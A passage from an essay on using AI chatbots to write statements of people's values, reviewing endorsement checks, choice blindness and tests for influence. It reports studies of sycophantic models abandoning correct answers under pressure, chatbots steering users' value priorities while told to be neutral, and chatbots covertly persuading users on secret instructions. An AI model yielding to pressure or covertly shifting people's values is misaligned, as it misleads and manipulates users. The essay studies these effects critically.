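| Look out for | "how others would feel" | Nothing |
| Look out for | "the full outcome" of the decision | The idea that she considers this now, since she said only that she once hadn't |
| Look out for | Chances to "look to the bible for guidance" | "Chances to" |
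| Conflict | In college, "I would have gotten an abortion", but I have since "changed my mind about being prochoice" | The linking words |
| Still to ask | Should ChatGPT take notice of how "scared" someone is, or help them see past it? | The whole question |

The last row is there because the transcript doesn't make clear what her fear meant to her. The chatbot treated fear as something she considers when she makes decisions, but she may have meant that it had stopped her from thinking about anyone else.

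Before she approves this card, the AI should tell her that the study is meant to produce guidance for all users and that her condition may be dropped. It should also ask whether she wants the line about college on a card that other people will read. She can leave the line out, though it explains her value better than anything else.

This version is longer than "Religious Adherence" and would be harder to combine with other people's cards. The marks could also lead people to reject a good word. "Loyalty" may be the word she had been looking for. If she said so, and could describe a time when following her faith had felt like loyalty, the word should stay, with a note of where it came from.

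## Asking the person whether the statement is right

An elicitation dialogue usually ends with an endorsement check, in which the AI shows people the statement it has written for them and asks whether it describes what they value. Most people say yes. Klingefjord and colleagues report that in their trial with 500 Americans, 97% of participants reached a values card and 89.1% felt well represented, defined as a rating of 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Participants said the process gave them a clearer idea of what mattered to them.

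No whole number of people out of 500 comes to 89.1%, so some of the sample presumably didn't answer. If only the people with a card answered, the figure would be 432 out of 485. The survey asked about "the values you submitted and voted for", so someone who was lukewarm about her own card could have answered with another person's card in mind, one she had voted for.

The figure is still informative, because if 40% of people had rejected their cards, nobody should use the method. Two other groups of 300 people voted on short comments on Pol.is, an online opinion platform. The interviews got better ratings on every relevant question, so people evidently prefer being interviewed to voting on short comments.

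Approval can't show that the cards were accurate, because we don't know how many people would have approved the wrong card. A pregnancy test that comes out positive for 90% of pregnant women is of little use if it also comes out positive for 80% of everyone else. In the trial, participants saw cards written for their own question mixed with cards written for the other two, and picked the ones they thought would be wise to apply to their own. They picked cards from their own question 38.2% of the time and cards from the others 38.3%. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards generalise, which may be right, but you would also expect this result if many cards were broad enough to please anyone.

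### Defending answers they never gave

People can approve, and even argue for, the opposite of what they said a few minutes earlier. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a trick clipboard to ask 160 people in a park how much they agreed with 12 moral statements. When participants turned back to the first page, a slip of paper had stuck to the back of the board, exposing reversed versions of some statements. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. The researchers asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

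Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one of the two reversals, and 53% argued at least once for the opposite of their original view so clearly that three independent raters all placed them on that side. Psychologists call this choice blindness. People who said they had strong moral convictions in general were just as prone to it. People noticed more reversals when they felt strongly about the particular statement, but they still missed about a third even when they had chosen the very end of the scale.

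The closest parallel to a values card comes from a study of voters in a Swedish general election. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered people's survey answers to put them in the opposite political camp, then summarised the altered answers for them. Participants detected at most 22% of the altered answers, and 92% of participants accepted the summary.

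People also miss swaps in text written by an AI. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two AI answers and then explain their choice, but sometimes swapped in the rejected answer before they explained. They failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose an explanation of how Lucifer came to be linked with the planet Venus, then praised the "specific and accurate information" in the other answer, which stated that Lucifer is a planet. Nine people never objected during the task but described the swap afterwards, so some people who notice a mistake don't mention it at the time.

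None of these experiments used values cards. The participants had good reason to trust that the page showed their own answers, whereas a card is openly the AI's draft, so people may read it more critically. But Ruth has no earlier card to compare hers with.

The effect also has limits. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) tried the political version in Argentina and found no change in how people intended to vote. Participants were less confident in altered answers than in their real ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. It may therefore be worth asking people how sure they are of each line on a card, since they might accept a wrong line with less confidence.

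People who show choice blindness may still have real values. Hall and colleagues point out that if every undetected reversal meant the person had no real attitude, half the population would have no views on the most prominent moral debates in the country. They suggest that people may instead be more open to the other side than their ratings imply. On that reading, Ruth could sincerely argue for staying on the ward or for leaving it. This is a kinder view of her, but it doesn't make the endorsement check more reliable, because she might honestly say yes to either card.

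### Descriptions that would suit anyone

In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 of his students a personality test. A week later he gave them all the same personality sketch, but led each student to believe it was individual. He had taken the text mostly from an astrology book, and it included statements that the student had a lot of unused ability and was sometimes sociable and sometimes reserved. On average, the students rated the sketch's accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5.

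A values card can still describe almost anyone, although its list of particular things to look out for should make that less likely. "Moments when I can be fully present with someone" would suit nearly every nurse in the country, and most of them would be pleased to hear it. Flattery probably makes people more likely to agree with such statements. In *Depolarizing American voters*, a choice-blindness study, false feedback on survey answers made people see themselves, at least briefly, as more open to rival candidates. The paper notes that this feedback presented them as open-minded, and that the result might have been different if the researchers had called them "wishy-washy".

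### An AI that gives way

People might catch more errors if the AI held to what they had said, but chatbots tend to give in. Wu also asked AI models to choose between two answers, then pressured them to change their answers. Across 13 models, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. Yet many of these models had firmly corrected Wu when he told them, without any pressure, that they had chosen the other answer. They could identify their original choice but abandoned it when someone seemed to want them to. Newer models have since overtaken those tested, which included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the test involved judging text rather than interviewing people.

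If an interviewer behaves like this, a person may approve a statement only because they have run out of objections. Suppose Ruth's draft card mentions the woman who waited two hours, and Ruth says that makes her sound careless. A friend might point out that she talked about that woman for twenty minutes, but an agreeable chatbot removes the line, apologises and asks again. After three rounds, Ruth approves a card that contains nothing she minds reading.

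The chatbot that interviewed the Christian participant in Klingefjord and colleagues' trial did the reverse, keeping its card and narrowing the question until she agreed. Either way, the person's approval is recorded, but it means little unless the record also includes their objections. Asking a second AI to confirm the card helps little if that AI also gives way as soon as the user disagrees.

### Why the person still has to be asked

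Only the person can say whether a statement of their values is right, so studying their behaviour can't replace asking them. Denise's sister knows her history, and an app may have a record of how she spends her evenings, but neither can tell whether she is proud of those evenings or desperate to change them. Taylor also holds that a person's own interpretation is part of what the value is. If Denise considers a description carefully, with all the evidence in front of her, and still can't recognise herself in it, then it doesn't express a value of hers, even if it predicts what she will do.

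So the person needs to recognize the statement as their own, but that isn't enough to show it is right. It also makes sense to give "no" more weight than "yes". People can easily say yes out of politeness or tiredness, or because the statement is well phrased, while saying no takes effort and usually means more questions. A "no" can be mistaken too, but leaving a true statement off someone's record for now usually does less harm than storing a false one under their name.

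### A month of chats and a chart of values

Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, did more than ask people whether a description was right. They had 20 people, mostly in their early twenties, text a chatbot called Day, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4. On average, participants had 8.5 sessions over 24 days and sent about 159 messages, on subjects such as work, games and dinner. Day's instructions were to chat like a curious friend and didn't mention values. Participants also filled in a 57-question version of Schwartz's survey, covering 19 values, and later spent about 90 minutes judging what an AI had made of their chats.

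In one part, they read four answers to the same question without knowing where each came from, and rated how much each sounded like them. Two of the questions were about wealth and about community versus individual freedom. The other three were questions that participants themselves would ask a potential friend. The table gives the average scores, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"):

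| What the AI used to write the answer | Wealth | Community | Own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| The participant's survey scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| The opposite of the participant's values | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

People could clearly tell answers based on their own values from answers based on the opposite values. But answers based on random values still scored above 3, which stood for "a little like me". Some participants said these answers were "nice", or general enough to fit any values, which is the Forer problem again. One man even gave both his own answer and its opposite a 6, because he agreed with different things in each.

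The AI also answered the 57 questions for each participant, using only the chats. Participants then saw two unlabelled charts, one from their own answers and one from the AI's, and chose the one that represented them better. Fifteen chose their own and five chose the AI's. If everyone had been guessing, a split at least that uneven would happen about 4% of the time, so most participants probably weren't just guessing.

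The five weren't necessarily mistaken, because the survey isn't a perfect measure of their values either. One of them had misread some of the questions. Another thought that Koreans tend to choose middle answers, and that she would answer more decisively if she took the survey again.

Overall, the AI's scores for the 19 values had a correlation of about 0.58 with the participants' own, where 1 means a perfect match in ranking and 0 means no relation. Yun and colleagues call this moderate. About 64% of the AI's scores were within one point of the participant's on the six-point scale, though two scores picked at random would be that close 44% of the time.

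The AI also tended to overestimate how much people cared about self-direction, meaning the freedom to think and act for themselves, and to underestimate how much they cared about tradition. Yun and colleagues suspect that this bias comes from the models' training data. Another possible cause is that people talk more about their own plans than about customs they take for granted. Asking people whether a statement is right is a poor way to catch this error, because few will object to hearing that they think for themselves.

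Some of the AI's evidence was silly. It concluded that one man didn't care about being wealthy partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab. In other cases it treated silence as indifference. One participant had rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6. The AI rated it 2 and explained on his behalf that it was "not really something I think about". When he read that, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." But plenty of people in safe countries value safety without thinking about it much. The AI seems to have talked him out of his own answer with a fluent explanation.

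A woman in the study had a similar but perhaps more useful experience. She had given caring for nature a 5, and the AI gave it a 2. She thought about it and said she did care a lot but wasn't doing much for the cause. Unlike the man, she kept her value and added a fact about her own behaviour that she could check. This looks more like the start of a reasoned revision, although nobody followed up to see if it led to anything.

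By the end, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. They had just spent an hour and a half looking at detailed portraits of themselves, so this may reflect how persuasive the portraits were. Yun and colleagues say they studied perceived alignment, not whether the AI was right. They recommend that an AI ask people for their own view first, show the messages behind each conclusion, and give reasons both for and against it.

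### Who you are and who you'd like to be

A person can also say yes to a statement because it describes someone they would like to become. In *Rewriting the Self*, Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people, nearly all graduate students, to write about something stressful. GPT-4o then rewrote each account in the first person, in more constructive terms. Fifteen people found the new text closer to the person they wanted to be, but 19 found it less true to their current self, and 22 felt less ownership of it. Some loss of ownership is unsurprising when someone else rewrites your text. Many people did benefit, since negative feelings fell for 17 of them.

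The new wording felt like people's own when it captured something precisely. The word "often" impressed one participant because "I don't" would have been too absolute. Another had never considered whether a past relationship was "beneficial" until the AI used the word, and she found it helped her reflect. The word may have clarified how she already saw the relationship or started to change how she saw it, and her being pleased with it doesn't show which.

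People stopped feeling that the statement was theirs when the AI smoothed over the worst moments or made promises for them. The person who liked the word "often" objected to the sentence "I commit to embrace my unique identity and values", because committing is hard and they didn't feel confident saying it aloud. They were open to suggestions from another voice, "as long as it doesn't pretend to be me."

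A statement on a values card, such as "I look for chances to be patient with my children", could be a description or a resolution. It would help to ask people separately whether they live by the statement now and whether they would like to. Both answers are useful, but a designer who stores a resolution as a description misrepresents the person, even if they approved the wording. It would also help to write the statement with "you" instead of "I" until the person has accepted it.

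### A check that a wrong card can fail

A better test would show people some wrong cards. Each person would see three unlabeled cards in random order: their own, one written for a stranger facing a similar decision, and a deliberately altered copy of their own. They would choose the one that best describes what they value, or "none of these".

Ruth's own card might include noticing when a frightened patient has gone quiet. The stranger's card would come from another nurse considering promotion, and would show whether Ruth's card is specific to her or would fit any nurse. The altered card would keep Ruth's stories but change what she looks out for in them, so that the patient's silence becomes a sign that the ward is running smoothly. If she can't tell the altered card from her own, she is responding to familiar details rather than to the value.

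Invented numbers show why this is worth the trouble. Suppose 100 people say whether a card expresses what they care about, once for their own card and once for a stranger's. In both of the systems below, 90 approve their own:

| | Approve own card | Approve stranger's card | Share of approved cards that are their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 80 | 90 of 170, or 53% |
| System B | 90 | 20 | 90 of 110, or 82% |

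Both systems could advertise 90% approval. But if you picked a card at random in system A, it would have a 50% chance of being the person's own, and learning that they had approved it would raise that only to 53%. A rejection would be more informative, lowering the chance to 33%, because people rejected 10 of their own cards and 20 of the strangers'.

Suppose the people in system A take the blind test, nobody picks "none of these", and 50 of the 100 choose their own card. Guessing alone would give about 33. If 25 people recognised their card and the other 75 guessed, a third of the guessers, another 25 people, would also be right, for a total of 50. So a system with 90% approval could be producing cards that only a quarter of people can recognise.

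Two nurses may well value the same thing, so approving a stranger's card isn't always an error. The difference between how often people approve their own card and how often they approve a stranger's therefore matters more than getting the second rate down to zero. Someone should also reword all three cards and give them the same length and polish, or people may pick their own just because they remember its phrases from the chat.

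Nobody has run this test on values cards. People would probably do better at it than in the choice-blindness experiments, because they can compare the cards side by side and know that some are wrong. In the *Self-delivered misinformation* experiment, each participant saw three altered answers, one at a time and without warning. People still corrected 61% of the altered answers, although 72% of participants missed at least one. After the test, the designer must tell people which card was altered and make sure it isn't stored, in case anyone has grown attached to it.

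### Waiting, and looking at decisions

Waiting a week before the test would help with the memory problem and let the pleasure of a good conversation wear off. But a delay alone won't expose a wrong card, because the false memories in Chan and colleagues' robbery experiment were just as common a week later. The delay is most useful if people say in their own words what matters to them before seeing the cards.

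A card should also explain something the person has already done. Before the dialogue starts, Ruth could write down two or three difficult decisions without giving her reasons. Later, a colleague who doesn't know what she decided would read one of the three cards and predict each decision. If her own card leads to no better predictions than the stranger's, it may be too vague to guide anyone. One decision can fit several values, as Ruth's two refusals of the manager's job show, so it is best to use decisions for which the cards imply different choices.

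Leaving her reasons out is important because people often give respectable ones. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants named urgency as their main reason for wanting AI help with an e-mail, but urgency didn't predict which e-mails they wanted help with. The paper suggests that people choose explanations that fit their image of themselves as careful professionals.

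Medical researchers look at later decisions instead. In trials of values-clarification exercises, patients rate how much various things matter to them, such as avoiding surgery or living longer, and researchers check whether the treatment each patient chooses fits those ratings. *Clarifying Values*, a review of methods for helping patients decide, found that explicit exercises reduced the share of choices that conflicted with patients' stated values by about four percentage points. The effect is small, but this is a much harder test than asking patients whether they liked the exercise.

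However, a match between a person's choice and their stated value doesn't rule out the possibility that the chatbot installed the value. If a chatbot talks Ruth into caring about rotas and she then takes the manager's job, her choice will match her stated value. The trials partly address this problem by comparing patients who did an exercise with patients who didn't, but a designer would also need a record of what each person cared about beforehand.

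These checks are mainly for judging a system before it goes into use, and they would need a few hundred people. A single correct pick by Ruth would prove little, because she had a one in three chance of getting it right by luck. A lighter version would do for Denise. The chatbot could show her its note beside one that makes a good case for valuing something else, such as security for her family, and ask which is closer and what is still wrong with that one. It could then ask again a week later before saving anything.

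## Testing whether a dialogue changes people's priorities

Talking to the chatbot might change Ruth's priorities, even if she picks her own card out of three and stands by it a week later. If the conversation made staffing matter more to her than it had before, an accurate card would record the new priority. Checking Ruth alone can't reveal this, because nobody knows what she would have said that evening without the chatbot. Researchers can test for an effect across a group by randomly assigning some people to have the conversation and then comparing their value priorities with those of the others.

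The biased autocomplete assistants shifted opinions in comparisons of this kind. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested chatbots that were supposed to stay neutral. Their participants didn't discuss their own values, but a designer could adapt the method to a dialogue in which people do.

### Three dilemmas and one conversation

Rahman and colleagues had 200 US adults give advice on three real dilemmas from Reddit, each of which set a person's own wishes against other people's needs. In one, someone must choose between a better-paid job elsewhere and staying in a city that they and their partner like. In another, an 18-year-old wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law for the family's reputation. In the third, a 23-year-old who pays half his family's rent and does most of the caring for a disabled sibling has just signed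 a lease two hours away.

Participants completed three rounds, each with a new dilemma. In each round, they read the dilemma, wrote at least 30 words of advice and filled in a third of the 57-question values survey that Yun and colleagues also used. Each question describes a person, and participants rated how much that person is like them, from 1 to 6.

Nobody used AI in the first or last round. In the middle round, 150 people discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, 50 with each, until they had sent five messages or ten minutes had passed. All three models had the same instructions, which were to act as a "thinking partner" and not to advocate any values, recommend anything or settle the dilemma. Every chat opened with the same question about what to weigh.

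The other 50 people, the control group, read a fixed AI text of about 350 words in the same chat window and couldn't reply. The text restated considerations already in the dilemma. Comparing the groups therefore shows what a conversation adds beyond reading an AI's list of points.

### From ratings to a measure of change

The survey's values fall into four groups. Openness to Change covers independence, novelty and pleasure, and Self-Enhancement covers success, wealth and power. Together they make up a person's personal focus. Social focus consists of Conservation, which covers security, tradition and following rules, and Self-Transcendence, which covers care for other people and for nature. A third of the survey has four, three, five and five questions on these groups, so Rahman and colleagues calculate the score like this:

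Personal-versus-social score = (4 × Openness + 3 × Self-Enhancement) ÷ 7 − (5 × Conservation + 5 × Self-Transcendence) ÷ 10

Suppose Ruth's average ratings are 4.5 for Openness, 3 for Self-Enhancement, 4 for Conservation and 5 for Self-Transcendence. Her personal average is 27 ÷ 7, or 3.86, and her social average is 45 ÷ 10, or 4.5. Her score is −0.64, so she puts more weight on the social side. If she then rated all three Self-Enhancement questions one point higher and changed nothing else, her score would rise by 0.43, to −0.21.

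Some people give high ratings to everything, so the researchers first subtract each person's average rating from their answers. This doesn't change the score above, because the same amount is subtracted from both halves, but it matters when they look at the four groups of values separately.

The next step is to compare changes:

Change relative to control = (chat group after − chat group before) − (control group after − control group before)

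In an invented example, a chat group goes from −0.40 to 0.10, a change of 0.50, while the control group goes from −0.35 to −0.25, a change of 0.10. The change relative to control is 0.40. Subtracting the control group's change removes any effect of the routine itself, such as that of answering questions about values straight after giving advice.

To express this as an effect size, *d*, the researchers divide it by 0.837, the standard deviation of everyone's first-round scores, which measures how much people differed to begin with. Here *d* would be 0.48, enough to move someone from the middle of the original group to above about 68% of it.

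### What the conversations changed

Right after the chats, all three groups had shifted towards personal focus:

| Chatbot | Change relative to control | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 |

The differences between the chatbots were small enough to be due to chance. On average, all the groups started on the social side, and the three chat groups moved to the personal side.

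Most of this came from Self-Enhancement, which rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points relative to control. Since it makes up three-sevenths of the personal half, it contributed about a quarter of a point to each shift. People mainly came to rate success, wealth and power as more important. Their reported concern for others changed less, with unadjusted ratings for Self-Transcendence falling by at most 0.2 points relative to control.

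Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models' own leanings are responsible, because earlier studies found that commercial models favour the priorities of rich Western societies. That would explain why three companies' models had the same effect. Alternatively, because each dilemma comes from someone with something to gain, a chatbot that lists what to weigh may simply write more about the gain. Researchers could check this by measuring how much of each chat dealt with each side.

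Whatever the cause, this was steering, which needn't be intentional. It doesn't look as if the chats only helped people see what they already cared about. If they had, some people should have found they were more ambitious than they thought and others less, and the average would have hardly moved. Most people may understate their ambition until they have talked a dilemma through, but then it would be odd for the effect to vanish by the next dilemma, as it did.

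Participants rated the three chatbots on seven measures, including likeability, intelligence and trustworthiness, and all three scored well. Together, the ratings explained 7.5% of the variation in how far people's priorities moved, which could easily be chance. A study of 150 people could have missed a modest link, but a designer can't rely on a satisfaction survey to detect steering.

The amount of wording people borrowed from the chatbot didn't explain how far their priorities moved either. Rahman and colleagues compared each person's advice with the messages from their own chatbot, and with messages that the same model had sent someone else about the same dilemma. The share of distinct content words in the advice that also appeared in the chatbot's messages was five to seven percentage points higher for the person's own chat, so people did borrow words. They didn't copy whole sentences,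 since the longest shared run averaged only one or two content words. Marking the AI's phrases in a values card would still show where the wording came from, but a card with few marks could record priorities that the AI had shifted.

### The return to normal

By the last round, the chat groups were within 0.1 points of the control group, mostly because the effect wore off. From the middle round to the last, the chat groups' scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points, while the control group's rose by 0.11. The control group's rise accounted for roughly a third of the narrowing. All four groups ended somewhat closer to personal focus than they began. Without a control group, the researchers might have reported this shift as a small lasting effect of the chatbots, when the routine itself was probably enough to produce it.

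The study could also have missed a small leftover effect. The researchers calculate that they had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.37 points between two chatbots. The control group was the same size, so roughly the same limit should apply to comparisons with it.

It is also unclear whether the shift faded because time had passed or because the subject had changed. Participants filled in the last survey only minutes after the middle one, but they had read and written about a new dilemma in between. The shift might have returned if they had gone back to the dilemma they discussed with the chatbot. Someone in an elicitation dialogue does go back to the subject they discussed, as Ruth will when she decides about the manager's job.

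A shift in priorities that lasts only ten minutes still matters if the AI writes the person's statement in that time. Rahman and colleagues warn that a profile collected right after a conversation may partly reflect what the conversation made prominent. If Denise had been talking about pay and seniority just before the chatbot wrote her note, they would still be in the note on Sunday, when she might no longer care about them.

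### Moving together without becoming alike

A group's average can shift without its members becoming more alike. If everyone moves 0.4 points in the same direction, the differences between them stay the same. To check for homogenization, Rahman and colleagues used a leave-one-out distance, which measures how far each person's scores on the four values are from the average of everyone else in their group. They squared the gap on each value, added the squares and took the square root.

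Each person is compared with the average of the others because including their own scores would pull the average toward them. Suppose three people score 1, 2 and 6 on a single value. The average of the first two is 1.5, so the third person is 4.5 points away from it. Including all three scores would raise the average to 3, and the third person would seem to be only 3 points away.

Right after the chats, these distances hadn't changed reliably compared with the control group. But in the last round, they were 8% to 22% smaller than at the start in the chat groups and 12% larger in the control group. The difference from the control group was clear for ChatGPT and Gemini, but not quite clear for Claude.

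The researchers then separated the direction of people's profiles, meaning the order in which they ranked their values, from the magnitude, meaning how far apart they rated them. Two nurses might both put caring for others first and ambition last, but one might rate them 6 and 1 and the other 4 and 3. People's profiles had become more similar in magnitude, but the researchers detected no convergence in direction.

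The study could reliably have detected only a large convergence in direction. The spread of people's directions narrowed by about 5 degrees, but a change had to be at least about 23 degrees to be reliably detected. That is about a quarter of the distance between neighboring groups of values, since the four groups are 90 degrees apart on the circle researchers use to arrange them.

The control group is also a problem here, because everyone in it who had the same dilemma read the same AI text. If AI-written considerations tend to make people's answers alike, the control group's answers would have become more alike too. The same problem affects the finding that the chat groups' written advice was no more uniform than the control group's. The chat groups' advice could certainly have become more uniform, since a model's replies to different people about the same dilemma scored about 0.89 for similarity,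 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, while the people's own messages scored between 0.49 and 0.56.

The narrowing in magnitude is hard to explain because it became clear only after the average shift had disappeared. Other researchers should replicate the finding before anyone bases a design on it.

### What a dialogue about oneself might do

The chat groups also spent more time on the middle round, typically 12 to 14 minutes compared with 9 in the control group. Some of the shift could come from thinking about a dilemma for longer, regardless of who or what one is talking to. No group worked through the middle round without any AI text. Everyone took part in a single session of about half an hour, so the study can't show whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate.

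The biggest limitation here is that participants were advising strangers. Ruth's fourteen years of experience might make her harder to sway through what a chatbot emphasizes. But she would also tell it more about herself and talk to it for longer, and its replies would be about her.

One experiment suggests that talking about yourself leaves you more open to influence. In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) had 92 Americans rate themselves on 20 personality traits before and after a chat with GPT-4o that averaged nine minutes. Half chose from a list of personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object. The rest discussed subjects such as why cats are popular on the internet. The researchers also had GPT-4o rate itself on the same traits.

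Li and colleagues found that after personal conversations with GPT-4o, people's descriptions of themselves were closer to GPT-4o's description of itself, and closer to one another. The changes were larger after longer chats. People may have taken on the chatbot's personality. Or an agreeable chat may have made them think better of themselves, which would have a similar effect because the chatbot probably rates itself highly on pleasant traits. People who changed more also enjoyed the conversation more, which fits the second explanation. Either explanation would be a problem for someone writing down what they value a minute later. Li and colleagues measured self-descriptions only just before and just after the chat, so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

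### How long other shifts have lasted

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, found effects on moral judgments that seemed to last two weeks. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. One act was a father requiring his son to become an airline pilot like him. Participants rated each act, talked with a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated the act again. For half the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and had secret instructions to lower any rating above 5 and raise any rating below it. For the other half, it chatted about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs.

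Ratings that the chatbot tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on average and were at 6.8 two weeks later. Only about half the participants had ratings that it tried to raise, and these rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on average, then to 4.7 two weeks later. As in Rahman and colleagues' study, people's opinions of the chatbots did not show which one was persuasive, because they found the persuasive and neutral ones about equally likeable and convincing.

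The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, so some of the change may have been due to chance. People who give an extreme rating tend to give a milder one next time, even without a conversation in between. Teng and colleagues checked for this by looking separately at acts that people had rated above 5 but hadn't discussed. Those ratings stayed the same during the session, so the immediate effect looks real. Over the next two weeks, though, they fell, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about level. The gap between the two therefore narrowed, and the lasting effect is probably smaller than the averages suggest.

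The experiment's effects outlasted those in Rahman and colleagues' study, perhaps because its chatbot was trying to persuade people and they later rated the same acts they had discussed. Someone who remembers a good argument about the airline pilot can use it again when rating the pilot's act, but it won't help them rate how much they care about success in general.

Studies of political persuasion suggest that most of the effect fades but some can last. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, contacted people again 5 to 10 months after an AI had tried to change their minds, and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, talking with an AI about their political beliefs made people less confident in those beliefs for up to 21 days, compared with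 talking to it about something else. An AI asked to strengthen people's views did not do so.

Small nudges don't seem to add up to much either. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran an experiment with 3,160 people, some of whom used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, the chatbot had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. This is reassuring about everyday chats in which values come up in passing. An elicitation dialogue is more like the single conversation in that it stays on one subject throughout, although it does not aim to persuade.

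### A test for an elicitation dialogue

Nobody has run a test like Rahman and colleagues' on a dialogue about people's own values. A good test would recruit people who face the same kind of real decision, such as whether to accept a job offer, so that their answers are comparable.

A few days before the dialogue, participants would describe the decision in their own words, fill in part of the values survey and divide 100 points among the things that matter to them in making it. Ruth might give 40 points to sitting with frightened patients, 30 to fixing the rota, 20 to money and 10 to her weekends. The points are necessary because the survey is too general for her case. Being present with patients and running an unhurried ward are both ways of caring for others, so a chatbot could move her from one to the other without changing her personal-versus-social score. Raters who don't know which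 group each participant is in would then sort everyone's items into a few common categories.

Chance would then assign each person to one of five groups, all of which would spend the same amount of time on the task:

| Group | What people do | What a difference from the full dialogue would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Full dialogue | Talk to the chatbot as designed | |
| Different model | Have the same dialogue with another company's model | The result depends on the model |
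| Questions only | Talk to the same model, which offers no summaries, examples or wordings | What the chatbot supplies moves people |
| Fixed AI text | Read AI-written considerations, then write about the decision | The exchange does something that reading doesn't |
| No AI | Answer fixed, open questions in writing | The AI does something that time and reflection don't |

The group without AI is the most important comparison. Comparing models with each other can't replace it, because ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved people the same way in Rahman and colleagues' experiment. A researcher who compared only those three would have found no difference and might have concluded that none of them was steering anyone.

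Of the possible changes to a chatbot's instructions, telling it not to supply facts or considerations looks more promising than telling it to be neutral. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI talked to people about conspiracy theories they believed. Belief fell by about 12 points, with no detectable difference when the AI wasn't instructed to persuade. When the AI couldn't use facts, belief fell by only about 4 points. People's values don't depend on facts in the same way, but a chatbot that lists considerations could also influence people without being told to.

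It would help to add a small group whose chatbot deliberately favours one consideration, such as money. If the test can't detect a shift in this group, finding none in the real dialogue would mean little. The researchers must tell these participants about the bias afterwards and delete their statements.

All the groups would repeat the 100-point exercise and another part of the survey right after the task and a week later. In the second session, they should also advise a stranger on a new dilemma, with a few survey questions after each task. If a shift appears only when people return to their own decision, it depends on the topic and hasn't just worn off. The order of the survey parts should vary between people. In Rahman and colleagues' pilot study, average scores on the three parts differed by up to 0.37 points for some values, nearly as much as the shifts the researchers were trying to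 measure.

The average change can also hide steering, because an agreeable chatbot might push each person further towards whatever they mentioned first. If one person mentioned patients and another mentioned money, their changes could cancel out. The analysis should also check whether people who talked to the chatbot moved further in the direction they were already leaning than the group without AI did. Anyone who moved a long way should have a chance to explain what the change corrected, since some may have revised their priorities for good reasons.

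### How many people it takes

For a comparison of two groups, a standard approximation gives the number of people each group needs:

People per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 1 in 20 when there is no real shift, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a shift of the chosen size. For *d* = 0.4, close to what Rahman and colleagues found, each group needs 15.68 ÷ 0.16 = 98 people.

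Measuring people beforehand can reduce this number because it removes some of the initial differences between them. With 50 people per group, Rahman and colleagues could reliably detect 0.372 points, or a *d* of 0.444. To detect a *d* of 0.4, their design would need about 50 × (0.444 ÷ 0.4)², or 62 people per group. But the 100-point exercise is untested and people's answers may vary more from day to day, so it is safer to plan for 98 per group.

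Comparing the full dialogue with four other groups means four chances of a false positive. A strict correction for this raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.50 and the required sample to 140 people per group. Some people also won't come back a week later. Teng and colleagues lost 6 of their 53 participants, and at that rate the researchers should recruit about 158 people per group, or 790 altogether.

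Even that sample may be too small for the later measurement. If half the shift has faded after a week, *d* is 0.2, and detecting it takes four times as many people, or 392 per group before allowing for any correction or dropouts.

A team that can't afford this could run only the full dialogue and the group without AI, with 98 people in each, and measure the immediate shift. If the measured shift is zero, the true *d* could still plausibly be as large as 0.28 in either direction, so the team should publish that range and not call the dialogue neutral. If there is a shift, the team should have the AI work from what people wrote before the dialogue, and wait at least a week before asking them to approve the statement.

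## Combining many people's statements without making them alike

Suppose Ruth's hospital interviews all its nurses. Nobody can plan a ward around 500 separate values cards, so someone has to combine them, and the nurses may end up sounding much more alike than they are. Klingefjord and colleagues had this problem in their 2023 trial, which aimed to produce one guide for ChatGPT from the answers of 500 Americans. They didn't want to take a vote or an average, because people need different values in different situations and an average discards what some of them have learned, which they call "choosing the fat middle of wisdom".

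The researchers merged cards that seemed to express the same value, then asked participants which values were wiser. The resulting moral graph has 85 values and 100 links. Each link runs from one value to another that participants judged wiser in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress.

### From 500 people to 85 values

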